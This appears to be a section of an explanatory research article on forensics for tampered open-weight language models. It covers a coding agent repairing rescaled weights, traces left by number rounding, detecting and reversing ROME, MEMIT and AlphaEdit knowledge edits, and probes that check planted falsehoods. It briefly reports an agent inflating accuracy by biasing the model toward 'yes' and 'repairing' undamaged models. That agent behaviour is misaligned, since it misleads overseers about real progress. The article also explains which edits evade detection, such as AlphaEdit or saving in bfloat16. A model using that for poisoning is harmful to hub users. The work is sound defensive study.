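A coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then tried to repair the models. It could read every weight and write a program to change them. It had a few example questions with answers and could have a limited number of attempts scored, but it had no undamaged copy and no information about where the damage was. In some sessions the agent was given the damaged weights as they were, and in others a copy rounded to bfloat16 values. Both copies gave the same answer to every test question.

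| Copy given to the agent | SmolVLM accuracy, before and after | LFM2-VL accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 38.5% → 83.9% | 55.5% → 72.5% |
| Rounded | 38.5% → 38.8% | 53.8% → 57.5% |
| Rounded, then low bits set on damaged weights | 46.9% → 72.9% | 47.9% → 76.0% |
| Rounded, then low bits set on healthy weights | 46.9% → 45.8% | No valid repair |

For comparison, the undamaged models scored 83.3% and 75.0% on the tests in the first two rows. (The last two rows have different starting scores because Aluguvelly used other test questions for SmolVLM and another checkpoint of LFM2-VL.)

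In all six sessions with unrounded SmolVLM weights, the agent noticed the low bits without prompting. For each affected row, it looked for a divisor that would turn the weights back into bfloat16 values, then divided and rounded. This restored all 1.77 million rescaled weights exactly. The agent could not tell from the low bits whether a row had been multiplied by, say, 1.4 or 0.7, because halving a bfloat16 value gives another bfloat16 value. It therefore chose the factor that brought the row's overall size closest to that of the unaffected rows.

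With the rounded SmolVLM weights, the agent left the model unchanged in five of six sessions. In the sixth, it changed healthy weights, and the model then gave one more correct answer about positions and fifteen fewer about colours.

On LFM2-VL the average gain was 17.1 percentage points with unrounded weights and 3.6 with rounded ones. Aluguvelly had multiplied some of this model's rows by as much as 5.15. In four of six sessions with rounded weights, the agent found rescaled rows by their size, but it never found the noise. In one session the agent got twelve more answers right by making the model more likely to say yes, so some of the 3.6-point gain did not come from repairs.

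Rounding also shifts the weights slightly, and that alone might have made the repairs harder. To check, Aluguvelly took rounded copies and moved each damaged weight by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows, at most 0.00000012. The agent again changed only damaged weights, and accuracy rose. When Aluguvelly shifted healthy weights in SmolVLM instead, the agent changed none of the damaged ones.

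A fixed script can find the low bits without an advanced AI system. One such script gained 40.6 points on SmolVLM, compared with the agent's 45.3, and made no changes to undamaged or rounded models. A hub could run a similar check with little compute, but it would also flag honest work, because fine-tuning a bfloat16 model in 32 bits and sharing the result in 32 bits also leaves low bits in the weights.

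### A trace that survives rounding

Rescaled rows remain detectable after rounding, as double-compressed photographs do, because the second rounding leaves some values unused and crowds others. The seven fraction bits of a bfloat16 weight form one of 128 codes, from 0 for numbers such as 1, 2 and 4 to 127 for numbers just below 2, 4 and 8. If a row contains weights with every code and someone multiplies it by 1.4, the roughly 55 codes for values between 1 and 1.43 give products between 1.4 and 2. Bfloat16 has about 77 values in that range, so about 22 go unused. The other 73 codes give products between 2 and 2.8, where bfloat16 values are twice as far apart, so they crowd into about 51 values.

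In general, a factor g between 1 and 2 leaves this many codes unused:

```
128 (2 − g)(g − 1) / g
```

The number is never more than about 22. It is zero when g is 1 or 2, because doubling a number changes only its exponent.

Each row of the rescaled SmolVLM matrix has 12,288 weights. Aluguvelly found that every row of the published version used all 128 codes. Multiplying one row by 1.65 and rounding it left 18 codes unused. When Aluguvelly ranked the rows of six damaged checkpoints by how unusual their histograms were, a randomly chosen rescaled row ranked above a randomly chosen healthy one at least 99.2% of the time. Ranking the rows by size worked just as well.

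The agent did not use this evidence on the ordinary rounded SmolVLM copies until the prompt included a hint to compare fraction bits across rows. On those six checkpoints, the hint raised accuracy by 19.7 points on average, while a similar hint about sign bits raised it by 0.7. But the fraction-bit hint also led the agent to "repair" all six undamaged versions, compared with two of the six without it. Aluguvelly also knew what the damage was when writing the hint, which someone checking a suspect file would not.

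Swapping rows or columns leaves no such trace, because it moves the stored numbers without changing them. Swapping two columns only reorders the numbers within each row, so the row's histogram and size stay the same. Swapping two rows moves their histograms with them. The agent found none of these swaps without a hint, though Aluguvelly ran only one short session for each test. When the prompt mentioned swapped columns, the agent found that SmolVLM's columns formed sixteen similar blocks and used the resemblance to undo 1,531 of 1,536 swaps. A hint about rows did not help, and neither hint worked on LFM2-VL.

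### Rounding and knowledge edits

None of these faults planted a fact, and a knowledge edit changes the weights differently. Rescaling leaves gaps because it multiplies every weight in a row by the same number. ROME instead adds a different amount to each weight, and that amount doesn't depend on the weight's own value, so the new values fill the gaps that a shared multiplier would leave. Aluguvelly reports that on SmolVLM, the histogram test did no better than chance at detecting a rank-one update of the same size as the rescaling. This is the closest thing to a published test of number-format traces on knowledge edits, and it covers one matrix in one model.

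Low bits could be more useful, if the attacker leaves them in the file. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of knowledge edits, loaded all its models in 32-bit format. If someone edited a bfloat16 model this way and shared the 32-bit result, most weights in the edited matrices would have nonzero low bits, while the low bits in the other matrices would all be zero. A ROME edit changes only one matrix, so the low bits would identify it. But the file would be twice the usual size, and saving it in the model's normal format would remove the trace even if the attacker didn't know about it. No one seems to have published a test of low bits on edited language models. Youssef and colleagues also look for edits using only the weights, but they examine the structure of the matrix instead.

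Saving in 16 bits can also erase part of the edit. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, use a weight of about 0.0123 as an example. The nearest bfloat16 value is 0.0123291, and the next one up is 0.0123901. An addition has to cover more than half of that gap, or about 0.00003, to have any effect after rounding:

```
0.0123291 + 0.00002 = 0.0123491   rounds back to 0.0123291
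0.0123291 + 0.00004 = 0.0123691   rounds up to   0.0123901
```

Rounding erases the smaller addition and increases the larger one by half. Singh (2026) gives the general rule in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. Bfloat16 loses every change smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and for some weights it loses changes of up to 1/256. An addition of 0.00002 to a weight of 0.001 would survive because it is 1/50 of the weight.

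Stronger edits lose less to rounding. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J has about 67 million weights, so a rank-one edit with a singular value of 1 changes a typical weight by about 0.00012. Rounding would erase a change of that size in any weight above about 0.06 but preserve it in weights below about 0.03. The losses probably matter little for most edits. RECT, an editing method included in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, deliberately discards the 60% of changes that are smallest relative to their weights, which are also the ones rounding is most likely to erase.

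Rounding can erase more of the effect of training when the learning rate is low. Proud and Fram trained the model Qwen3-8B to lose its ability to program in Perl and compared it before and after saving it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. In early runs, the drop in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. They also retrained a model that had lost the skill. At the lowest learning rate, saving in 16 bits erased 82% of the recovered performance, but at rates at least ten times higher, almost all of it remained.

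Because rounding erases small changes, many weights in a fine-tuned model remain exactly equal to those of its base model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that further training with reinforcement learning or on preferences between answers left 26% to 79% of the weights unchanged in models of seven to eight billion weights. Singh examined 40 fine-tuned copies of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, and found that typically 22% of the weights in six matrices were identical to the base model's, compared with 0.1% in a model trained from scratch. A checker with a candidate base model can therefore use exact matches as evidence that a model was fine-tuned from it, even if the description page names a different base.

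## Traces of an edit inside a weight matrix

Saving an edited model in its usual number format removes the low-bit traces but not the edit itself. A rank-one edit changes thousands of rows of a matrix in a regular pattern that a checker can look for. Image examiners use a similar idea to find pasted objects that a forger has resized or rotated.

### Resized regions in photographs

A person pasted into a photograph rarely fits the scene without some enlarging or turning. To do this, an editing program has to fill in pixels that fall between the original ones, and it calculates them as weighted averages of nearby pixels. Specialists call this resampling. Suppose a program stretches a row of four pixels, with brightness 10, 20, 40 and 30, into seven by inserting an average between each pair:

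```
Pixel                        10   15   20    30   40    35   30
Average of its neighbours         15   22.5  30   32.5  35
Difference                        0    2.5   0    7.5   0
```

Every second pixel equals the average of its neighbours, so its difference from that average is zero. Rotations and other enlargement factors produce different repeating patterns.

Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, showed that a program can find such patterns in any part of an image without a watermark or signature. The examiner doesn't know the averaging weights or which pixels the editor calculated with them, so the program guesses the weights, estimates which pixels fit them, uses those pixels to improve the guess, and repeats. It worked on uncompressed images and on lightly compressed JPEG and GIF files. Stronger JPEG compression interferes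 because its eight-pixel blocks leave their own repeating pattern. In Laser Focus World's *Algorithm detects nonwatermarked digital forgeries*, Farid said that each of his group's tools "can be foiled by experts", but that using them together makes tampering harder to get away with.

Resampling also changes the singular values of a picture. If every second column in a block of pixels is the average of its neighbours, about half of the columns add no new information. About half of the singular values would then be zero if rounding did not add a little noise. *An SVD Approach to Forensic Image Resampling Detection* (Vázquez-Padín, Comesaña and Pérez-González, 2015) demonstrated this on a 512 by 512 pixel block from a picture enlarged to twice its size. About 256 of the 512 singular values stayed well above the rounding noise, and the rest dropped sharply. A block from an unaltered picture had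 no such drop until almost the last singular value.

Their detector checks whether one singular value far down the list is unusually small. They tested it on 32-by-32-pixel blocks from 1,317 uncompressed photographs. It worked better as the enlargement approached a factor of two and had difficulty with enlargements of 20% or less.

### The pattern that an edit adds

A rank-one edit also leaves a pattern across the whole weight matrix, because it adds a multiple of the same row of numbers to every row. A program could in principle find this pattern, as it can find the repeating averages in a resized picture.

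The comparison with resampled images has limits. An editing program calculates a resampled pixel entirely from its neighbours, but an edited weight is the old weight plus an addition. A checker also can't predict a weight from the ones beside it, because neighbouring weights have no special connection, unlike neighbouring pixels, which usually belong to the same object. Someone could reorder the columns of the matrix W, with a matching change to the matrix before it, and the model would give the same answers. A forger who resizes a pasted object leaves the rest of the picture alone, but an edit can run through the whole matrix, so the checker has to compare the matrix with other layers or other models.

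The effect on the singular values is different too. Resampling makes the small ones collapse, while an edit can make the largest one grow. The ROME example above started from the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, and ended with a matrix with rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1). For a two-by-two matrix, the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and their product is the size of the determinant:

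```
Sum of squared entries    1.4² + 1.6² + 0² + 1²  =  5.52
Determinant               1.4 × 1 − 1.6 × 0      =  1.4

s₁² + s₂² = 5.52
s₁ × s₂   = 1.4       so   s₁ ≈ 2.27   and   s₂ ≈ 0.62
```

The largest singular value has risen from 1 to about 2.27. The strongest pattern in the edited matrix also resembles the edit. Its row points in the direction (0.58, 0.82), and the row that ROME added points in (0.24, 0.97). The cosine similarity between them is 0.93, where 1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite.

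A trained matrix already has some strong patterns, and an edit may not be stronger than they are. For example, adding 2 to the bottom-right number of a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) changes the singular values from 10 and 1 to 10 and 3. The edit changes neither the largest singular value nor its pattern.

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Youssef and colleagues found both situations in real models. They compared ROME's edits with the strongest patterns in the edited matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the similarity with the strongest pattern averaged 0.98. In GPT-J, it averaged 0.77 with the strongest pattern and 0.45 with the next. In Llama 3 8B, it averaged only 0.20 with the strongest pattern and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the next three, so the edit was spread over several patterns that also contained much of the original matrix.

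### Finding an edited matrix

A checker with only the suspect file can see the 2.27 but not the 1 that came before it. To find an edit, the checker needs a measurement whose value in edited matrices differs from its typical value in unedited ones. Youssef and colleagues tried two such measurements.

The measurement that needs less computation compares the rows of a matrix with each other. In a large trained matrix, the rows point in almost unrelated directions, so the average cosine similarity between pairs of rows is close to zero. An edit moves every row along the same line, which makes two rows more alike if they move the same way and less alike if they move in opposite ways.

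Whether the average similarity rises depends on how evenly the rows split between the two directions. If 80% move one way and 20% the other, 68% of pairs move together (0.8² + 0.2²) and 32% move apart, so the average rises. If the rows split evenly, half of the pairs move together and half move apart, and the effects cancel if the movements are about the same size. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction. In Llama 3, the rows split roughly evenly.

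In GPT-2 XL, edits to facts about twin cities raised the edited matrix's average row similarity from 0.00009 to about 0.018, an increase of over 175 times. In GPT-J, the largest average increase was over 25 times, for facts about what a place is named after, but a few extreme cases account for much of that figure. For most kinds of fact, similarity in the edited GPT-J matrices rose to 8 to 15 times its original value. Llama 3 showed no significant rise.

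A checker who doesn't know where the attacker made the edit could apply this test to every layer and look for one that stands out. On the two GPT models, Youssef and colleagues found that edited matrices were easy to tell from unedited matrices across all layers. But those models date from 2019 and 2021. The test fails on Llama 3 for a clear mathematical reason, so a more sensitive version of the same average would probably not help.

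They also measured how much the model depends on the strongest patterns in a matrix. They made 16 versions of each model by removing 0 to 15 of the strongest patterns from one matrix. Each version continued the same 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens, and the researchers counted the different continuations of each passage. A passage scored 1 if every version continued it the same way and 16 if every version continued it differently.

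| Model | Different continuations, unedited | Different continuations, edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.36 | 1.84 |

The passages had nothing to do with the planted facts, so the checker doesn't need to guess what the attacker changed. An edit this strong affects the model's output on unrelated text once someone starts removing its largest patterns. The test also works to some extent on Llama 3, where row similarity fails.

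It is still some way from a usable detector. The table gives averages over many edits, and Youssef and colleagues did not set a threshold or report how many edited and unedited matrices it would misclassify. They also compared the same matrix before and after an edit. Someone with only the suspect file doesn't have the earlier score and would have to use scores from other layers or similar models as a baseline, which may differ for reasons unrelated to editing. They also removed patterns only from the matrix they had edited. A checker who doesn't know which layer was edited would have to repeat the test on each one, 48 times for GPT-2 XL, and each repetition would increase the chance of a false alarm.

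### Reading the planted answer from the weights

Youssef and colleagues built EditScope to identify what an attacker planted once a checker has found the edited matrix. It trains the model itself to output the planted answer.

They first made hundreds of edited copies of a matrix, each with one known false fact, and added five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary. In each training step, they put one of the edited matrices into the model and gave the model the same five tokens as input. They kept the edited matrix fixed and adjusted other weights in the same layer so that the model would output that matrix's false answer. Since the input never changes, the model can output the false answer for each matrix only by using differences between the matrices.

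The training set contained 600 edited matrices covering 20 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. Youssef and colleagues then tested the trained model on 300 new edits of the same kinds and 330 edits of 11 kinds it had not seen. Editors other than ROME change several matrices, and for these they trained the layer before the edited ones. The table gives the percentage of edits for which EditScope produced the right answer.

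| Editor | Model | Familiar kinds of fact | New kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

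With r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, scores on familiar kinds of fact ranged from 88.5% on Qwen2.5 to 99.7% on GPT-2 XL. Youssef and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to overfitting, in which the model gives the planted answer too high a probability after a ROME edit. That would explain why five meaningless tokens are enough to make the model produce that answer.

EditScope's accuracy of 88% to 99% was measured on matrices that each contained exactly one edit, and the researchers knew where it was and which editor had made it. The figure is therefore not the share of tampered models that EditScope would detect. EditScope never trained on an unedited matrix, so it cannot report that there is no edit and would presumably still output some name or place. It also outputs only the planted answer. On PoisonGPT it might at best have output Gagarin, and a checker would still have had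 to work out that the question was about the moon.

Youssef and colleagues made EditScope's training matrices by editing the original model. They describe the method as working without the original weights, but this is true only when it examines a suspect matrix. A checker who can make the same training edits has a clean copy of the model and can subtract its weights from the suspect's, which gives much more information, including the subject of the edit. A checker without a clean copy could try making the training edits on the suspect model, but Youssef and colleagues did not test this.

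A simpler classifier can sometimes tell what kind of fact an attacker changed. Youssef and colleagues condensed each ROME-edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a standard classifier, logistic regression, on 50 examples of each kind. Choosing between two kinds, it was right 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 92% on Llama 3. With 30 kinds, it was right 65% and 27% of the time respectively, compared with under 4% for random guessing. Together with EditScope's answer, even a short list of likely kinds would leave a checker with far fewer questions to ask the model.

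### Removing an edit

If an edit makes up most of the strongest pattern in a matrix, removing that pattern should remove the edit. Youssef and colleagues split the edited matrix into its patterns, removed up to 15 of the strongest, and put the rest back into the model. This requires no training or knowledge of the planted fact, but the user must know which matrix to change.

The method also removes part of the original matrix. In the two-by-two example, taking away the pattern with singular value 2.27 leaves this:

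```
Edited matrix      Strongest pattern      What remains

1.4   1.6          1.22   1.73             0.18   -0.13
              −                     =
0     1            0.47   0.67            -0.47    0.33
```

The remainder is nothing like the original matrix, which had 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But this matrix has only two patterns, so removing one takes away half of them. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J has 4,096 patterns, so removing a few does far less damage.

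The researchers tested the method on 310 ROME edits in each of four models. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Patterns removed | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

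These are the best results for each model. A checker would not know the best number of patterns to remove, though the choice matters little for the two GPT models. Removing two patterns restored 88% of the answers in GPT-2 XL and 73% in GPT-J. In Llama 3, it restored only 28%, which fits the finding that its edits are spread over several patterns.

Removing a falsehood is easier than recovering the fact it replaced. One edit changed Llama 3's answer for the musician Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after the repair the answer was the United States. In Qwen2.5, the repair failed to remove an edit that named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. In other cases, the repaired model's answer differed from the original only in wording, so comparing single tokens makes the results look a little worse than they are. For example, GPT-2 XL's description of David Beckham was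 "soccer player" before the edit and "footballer" after the repair.

The repair also partly restored the rest of the model's behaviour. Youssef and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the original model's, with zero meaning that the probabilities are identical. The repair reduced the divergence from 11.6 to 0.2 in GPT-J and from 9.0 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5. Removing 15 patterns left Llama 3's scores on six standard language tests about the same. A hub could therefore use this repair on a suspicious matrix without ruining the model, but it couldn't be sure that the falsehood was gone.

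Editors that change several matrices gave mixed results. For MEND, removing one pattern from each edited matrix restored 74% of the answers in GPT-2 XL and 71% in GPT-J. Removing more lowered these figures, to 11% in GPT-J after a second pattern. For MEMIT, the best results were 55% in Qwen2.5, after removing 33 patterns per matrix, and 75% in Mistral 7B, after removing 54.

### Why AlphaEdit is harder to detect

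EditScope's accuracy falls from over 90% to under 3% on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues used only successful edits, so the falsehood is still in the weights, but the trained model can't find it there.

AlphaEdit appears to avoid overfitting. ROME strengthens the planted answer so much that the model can produce it even from meaningless input, whereas an AlphaEdit edit affects little besides the questions it targets. The restriction that protects ordinary keys from AlphaEdit's changes also removes the side effects that EditScope depends on.

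The same restriction makes AlphaEdit edits hard to remove. Suppose a matrix has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and ordinary keys all point along (1, 0). AlphaEdit may then change only the second column, and it adds 2 to the bottom-right number. The strongest pattern, with singular value 10, produces the responses to ordinary keys and contains none of the edit. Removing it would destroy the model's normal responses and leave the falsehood in place.

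In a real matrix, an edit of this kind can lie hundreds or thousands of places down the list. For single AlphaEdit edits, Youssef and colleagues got their best results by removing 475 patterns (about 30%) from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 (more than half) from each in Llama 3. These removals restored 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama 3.

Those rates are roughly 15 percentage points lower than for ROME. The sample outputs were still fluent, and Llama 3 again placed the Autonomous University of Madrid in Madrid, not in Sweden. But the six language tests covered only the removal of 15 patterns after ROME edits, so the wider effect of removing 2,162 is unknown. A checker would also have to know how many patterns to remove, because stopping at 15, which is enough for most ROME edits, would leave an AlphaEdit edit largely intact.

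The number of planted facts affected removal less than the choice of editor did. When Youssef and colleagues planted 1,000 facts at once with AlphaEdit, the best removal restored 81% of the original answers in GPT-2 XL and 63% in Llama 3, almost the same as for single edits. When they used MEMIT, the best rates were 47% in Qwen2.5 and 67% in Mistral 7B, somewhat lower than for single edits.

AlphaEdit's code is public, and an attacker who chose it only because it damages models less than ROME would also defeat EditScope, even though AlphaEdit was not designed to hide edits. Youssef and colleagues ran the row-similarity and changed-continuation tests only on ROME edits, so their results don't show whether either test would do better against AlphaEdit. If AlphaEdit's changes hardly affect the strongest patterns, a test that removes 15 of them seems unlikely to reveal much.

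### Removing some edits and keeping others

Removing the strongest patterns erases useful edits, such as one that updates the name of a head of state, along with harmful ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to remove only chosen edits.

Jiang and colleagues weaken individual numbers in the column and row that make up each pattern, rather than deleting whole patterns. They take the 256 strongest patterns in GPT-2 XL, or the 512 strongest in larger models, and multiply each of these numbers by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. They then train the factors on questions about the facts to be removed.

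The original model isn't available as a training target, so Jiang and colleagues make a rough substitute by deleting all the selected patterns from a copy of the suspect model. They train the multipliers to reproduce the substitute's answers to the chosen questions. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last one of the subject's name, where editors such as ROME attach the new fact. Finally, the method rescales each column and row to its original length, which helps preserve the other edits.

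In the main test, each model contained 100 edits and the researchers tried to remove 50. They checked how often the model's next token matched the original model's for the removed facts, and the edited model's for the facts they wanted to keep. These are some of the results on CounterFact, in percent:

| Editor | Model | Removed facts matching the original, before → after | Other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
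| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21 → 96 | 74 |
| ROME | Mistral 7B | 31 → 84 | 90 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 28 → 76 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 33 → 84 | 84 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 36 → 40 | 61 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 26 → 50 | 57 |

Deleting all the selected patterns from the ROME-edited models preserved only 21% to 31% of the edits that the researchers wanted to keep, so selective removal is better for this purpose. Removing one fact at a time disturbed the other edits less. In GPT-J with ROME edits, it preserved 93% of them, compared with 89% when 50 facts were removed together.

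AlphaEdit is again difficult to handle. In GPT-J, Jiang and colleagues' method barely changed the answers about the removed facts, yet it disturbed more than a third of the other edits. They suggest that editors which change several layers mix the edits together, so a method that repairs one layer at a time can't separate them. In Llama 3, another reason may be that the method adjusts only the 512 strongest patterns, far fewer than the 2,162 that Youssef and colleagues had to remove.

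The table probably overstates how thoroughly the repair removes the falsehoods, because the researchers trained and tested the multipliers on rewordings of the planted facts. When they prompted the repaired ROME-edited models with the exact wording used for the edit, only 46–59% of the answers matched the original model's, compared with 0–5% before the repair. A user who happened to use the attacker's phrasing would still have received a changed answer for about half of the falsehoods.

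Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the chosen facts back with AlphaEdit, using the substitute model's answers as the new values. When they removed 50 ROME edits from the CounterFact models, this method repaired about as many facts as selective removal in Llama 3 and somewhat fewer in GPT-2 XL, but it kept more of the other edits in every model. On another set of facts, ZsRE, it kept fewer of the other edits. In GPT-2 XL it kept 47%, compared with 77% for selective removal.

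Both approaches require knowing which subjects and relations the attacker changed and which layers contain the edits, and a blind checker has neither piece of information. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier detection step identifies the edited facts, and they did not test what happens when that step makes mistakes.

### Detectors trained on whole models

All the tests so far start from a theory about what an edit does to a matrix. Another approach is to train a neural network to tell modified models from unmodified ones, using many examples of each. Such a network is called a metanetwork because it takes another network's weights as input.

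Two models can give identical answers while storing their weights in different orders. A metanetwork that reads the weights as one long list would have to learn separately that each order means the same thing. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by turning each model into a graph. The points in the graph represent the model's internal units, and each connection carries a weight. A network that processes graphs uses only the connections between points, so reordering the units makes no difference.

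To test the idea, they trained 4,000 small language models on the works of Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with LoRA, changing a random selection of matrices in each. The best graph metanetwork detected whether a model had been fine-tuned with 86% accuracy. An earlier graph method reached 84%, and ordinary networks that take the weights as a list scored 50%, which is chance.

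Wolanowsky and colleagues also tried to identify which weights the fine-tuning had changed, this time using only the fine-tuned models. Their metanetwork labelled 95% of the weights correctly, whereas labelling every weight "unchanged" would have been right about 76% of the time. On macro-F1, which gives the changed and unchanged groups equal importance and has a maximum of 1, the metanetwork scored 0.95 and an ordinary network 0.43. This kind of map could show which matrices to examine, information that most of the editing tests lack, and it doesn't require a copy of the original model.

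But fine-tuning is not evidence of tampering, and a detector that flagged every openly fine-tuned model on a hub would not be very useful. Wolanowsky and colleagues did not test knowledge edits. Knowledge edits and LoRA updates are both low-rank changes, so a metanetwork might learn to detect edits too. It would then have to distinguish edits from LoRA updates, and a single ROME edit usually changes only one matrix, so there is much less to detect.

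The method also needs every weight of the suspect model and a large collection of labelled examples. The test models had three to five million weights each, and GPT-J has over a thousand times as many. Wolanowsky and colleagues expect much larger models to need specially designed graph methods. Training thousands of GPT-J-sized models from scratch would cost too much, so a hub would probably have to modify copies of published models instead.

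## Signs of an edit in the model's answers and internal states

Image examiners can also set aside the stored numbers and check whether the things in a picture fit together. In a scene lit only by the sun, for example, every shadow has to agree with one position of the sun. Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows*, turned this into a test. A straight line from a point in a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads to the light source, and it stays straight in the photograph. If there is only one light, all these lines must meet at one point, which may lie outside the frame. Suppose a photograph shows two posts and a person:

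```
              Tip of shadow   Top of object   Line through both
Left post     (1, 2)          (2, 4)          y = 2x
Right post    (7, 2)          (6, 4)          y = 16 − 2x
Person        (5, 1)          (5, 3)          x = 5
```

The lines from the posts meet at (4, 8), so the light must be there. The person's line misses that point, which suggests that someone added the person later.

In real photographs, an examiner often can't tell which part of an object cast which part of a shadow. The examiner therefore marks a wedge wide enough to contain the true line, and a program checks whether any point lies inside all the wedges. Kee and colleagues found that the shadows in a 1969 photograph of the moon landing, which conspiracy theorists call a fake, are consistent with a single light. In a frame from an insurance commercial, the shadow of a boy flying through the air was not consistent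 with the shadows of his parents and the house.

Reflections allow a similar test. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in the real scene, so they should converge on one point in the picture (*How to Detect Faked Photos*, American Scientist). *Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections* (O'Brien and Farid) uses this geometry to look for reflections that a forger has inserted. *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) begins to check the lighting in pictures from DALL-E 2, an image generator with no explicit model of geometry or physics.

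Shadows survive when a photograph is compressed or shrunk, and people often overlook even large lighting errors, so a forger may leave one in. But a photograph with consistent shadows may still be forged.

### Consequences of a planted fact

A checker can question a language model in much the same way, because its answers about a fact and its consequences should agree. Suppose an attacker edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model may still describe the tower as beside the Seine and near the Champ de Mars, because the edit changed only the city.

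Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. According to *ChainEdit* (2025), Cohen and colleagues were the first to test them systematically, in a 2024 benchmark called RippleEdits. The benchmark checks whether facts that follow from the edited one change with it and whether unrelated facts stay the same. *ChainEdit* describes the hardest part as logical generalization, which requires the model to combine the new fact with what it already knows.

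In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often edited models do this. They planted false facts and asked questions that need two or more steps, such as who leads a certain person's home country. The table gives the percentage of planted facts each model stated when asked directly, and the percentage of multi-step questions for which its final answer fitted the planted facts.

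| Editor | Model | Planted fact stated | Multi-step answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 100 | 21 |
| ROME | Mistral 7B | 86 | 24 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 18 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 92 | 16 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 86 | 22 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 16 |

The multi-step scoring was lenient, because the model needed only one suitable answer across several wordings of each question. A checker who already suspected a particular fact would therefore have a good chance of finding a contradiction. But the contradiction alone would be weak evidence, because models of this size also make mistakes on multi-step questions about unedited facts. The checker would need to show that the model contradicts itself more often about this fact than about similar ones.

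Plausible changes spread further into a model's related answers. When Mao and colleagues also used ROME to insert updates that reflected real changes in the world, the multi-step score for Llama 3 rose from 21% to 46%. Some of those updates may have agreed with information already in the model, which would have made them easier to integrate. Still, a falsehood that resembles recent news would probably produce fewer contradictions than one that changes the location of a famous tower.

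Consistency tests are much less useful against synthetic-document fine-tuning, because the model learns many of the claim's consequences along with the claim, as it did with the wrong baking temperature.

### Arguing with the model and probing its internal states

Slocum and colleagues also tried to get their models to reject the planted facts. In one test, they used the prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that contained the planted claim. In a third, a second AI model pointed out contradictions and argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

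Facts planted with AlphaEdit did not hold up under this pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the falsehood and often defended it with details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

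The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Testing the same claim in several kinds of task can expose an absurd falsehood, although users are also least likely to believe an absurd one.

A model's internal states might reveal an edit that its answers don't, but a probe that checks those states for truth can also be misled. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model holds for each token after each layer. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, to judge from the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B whether a statement was true. For most facts planted with synthetic documents, the probe labelled the falsehood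 as true and the real fact as false, so a checker who relied on it would accept the attacker's version.

A probe trained to find planted falsehoods did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Without the planted true facts, the probe could have learned to recognise anything that came from synthetic documents.

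This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it detects false news less reliably than false science. It missed every falsehood about events after the model's training data ended, such as a claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The five falsehoods about slightly earlier events included a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league, and the probe missed three of them.

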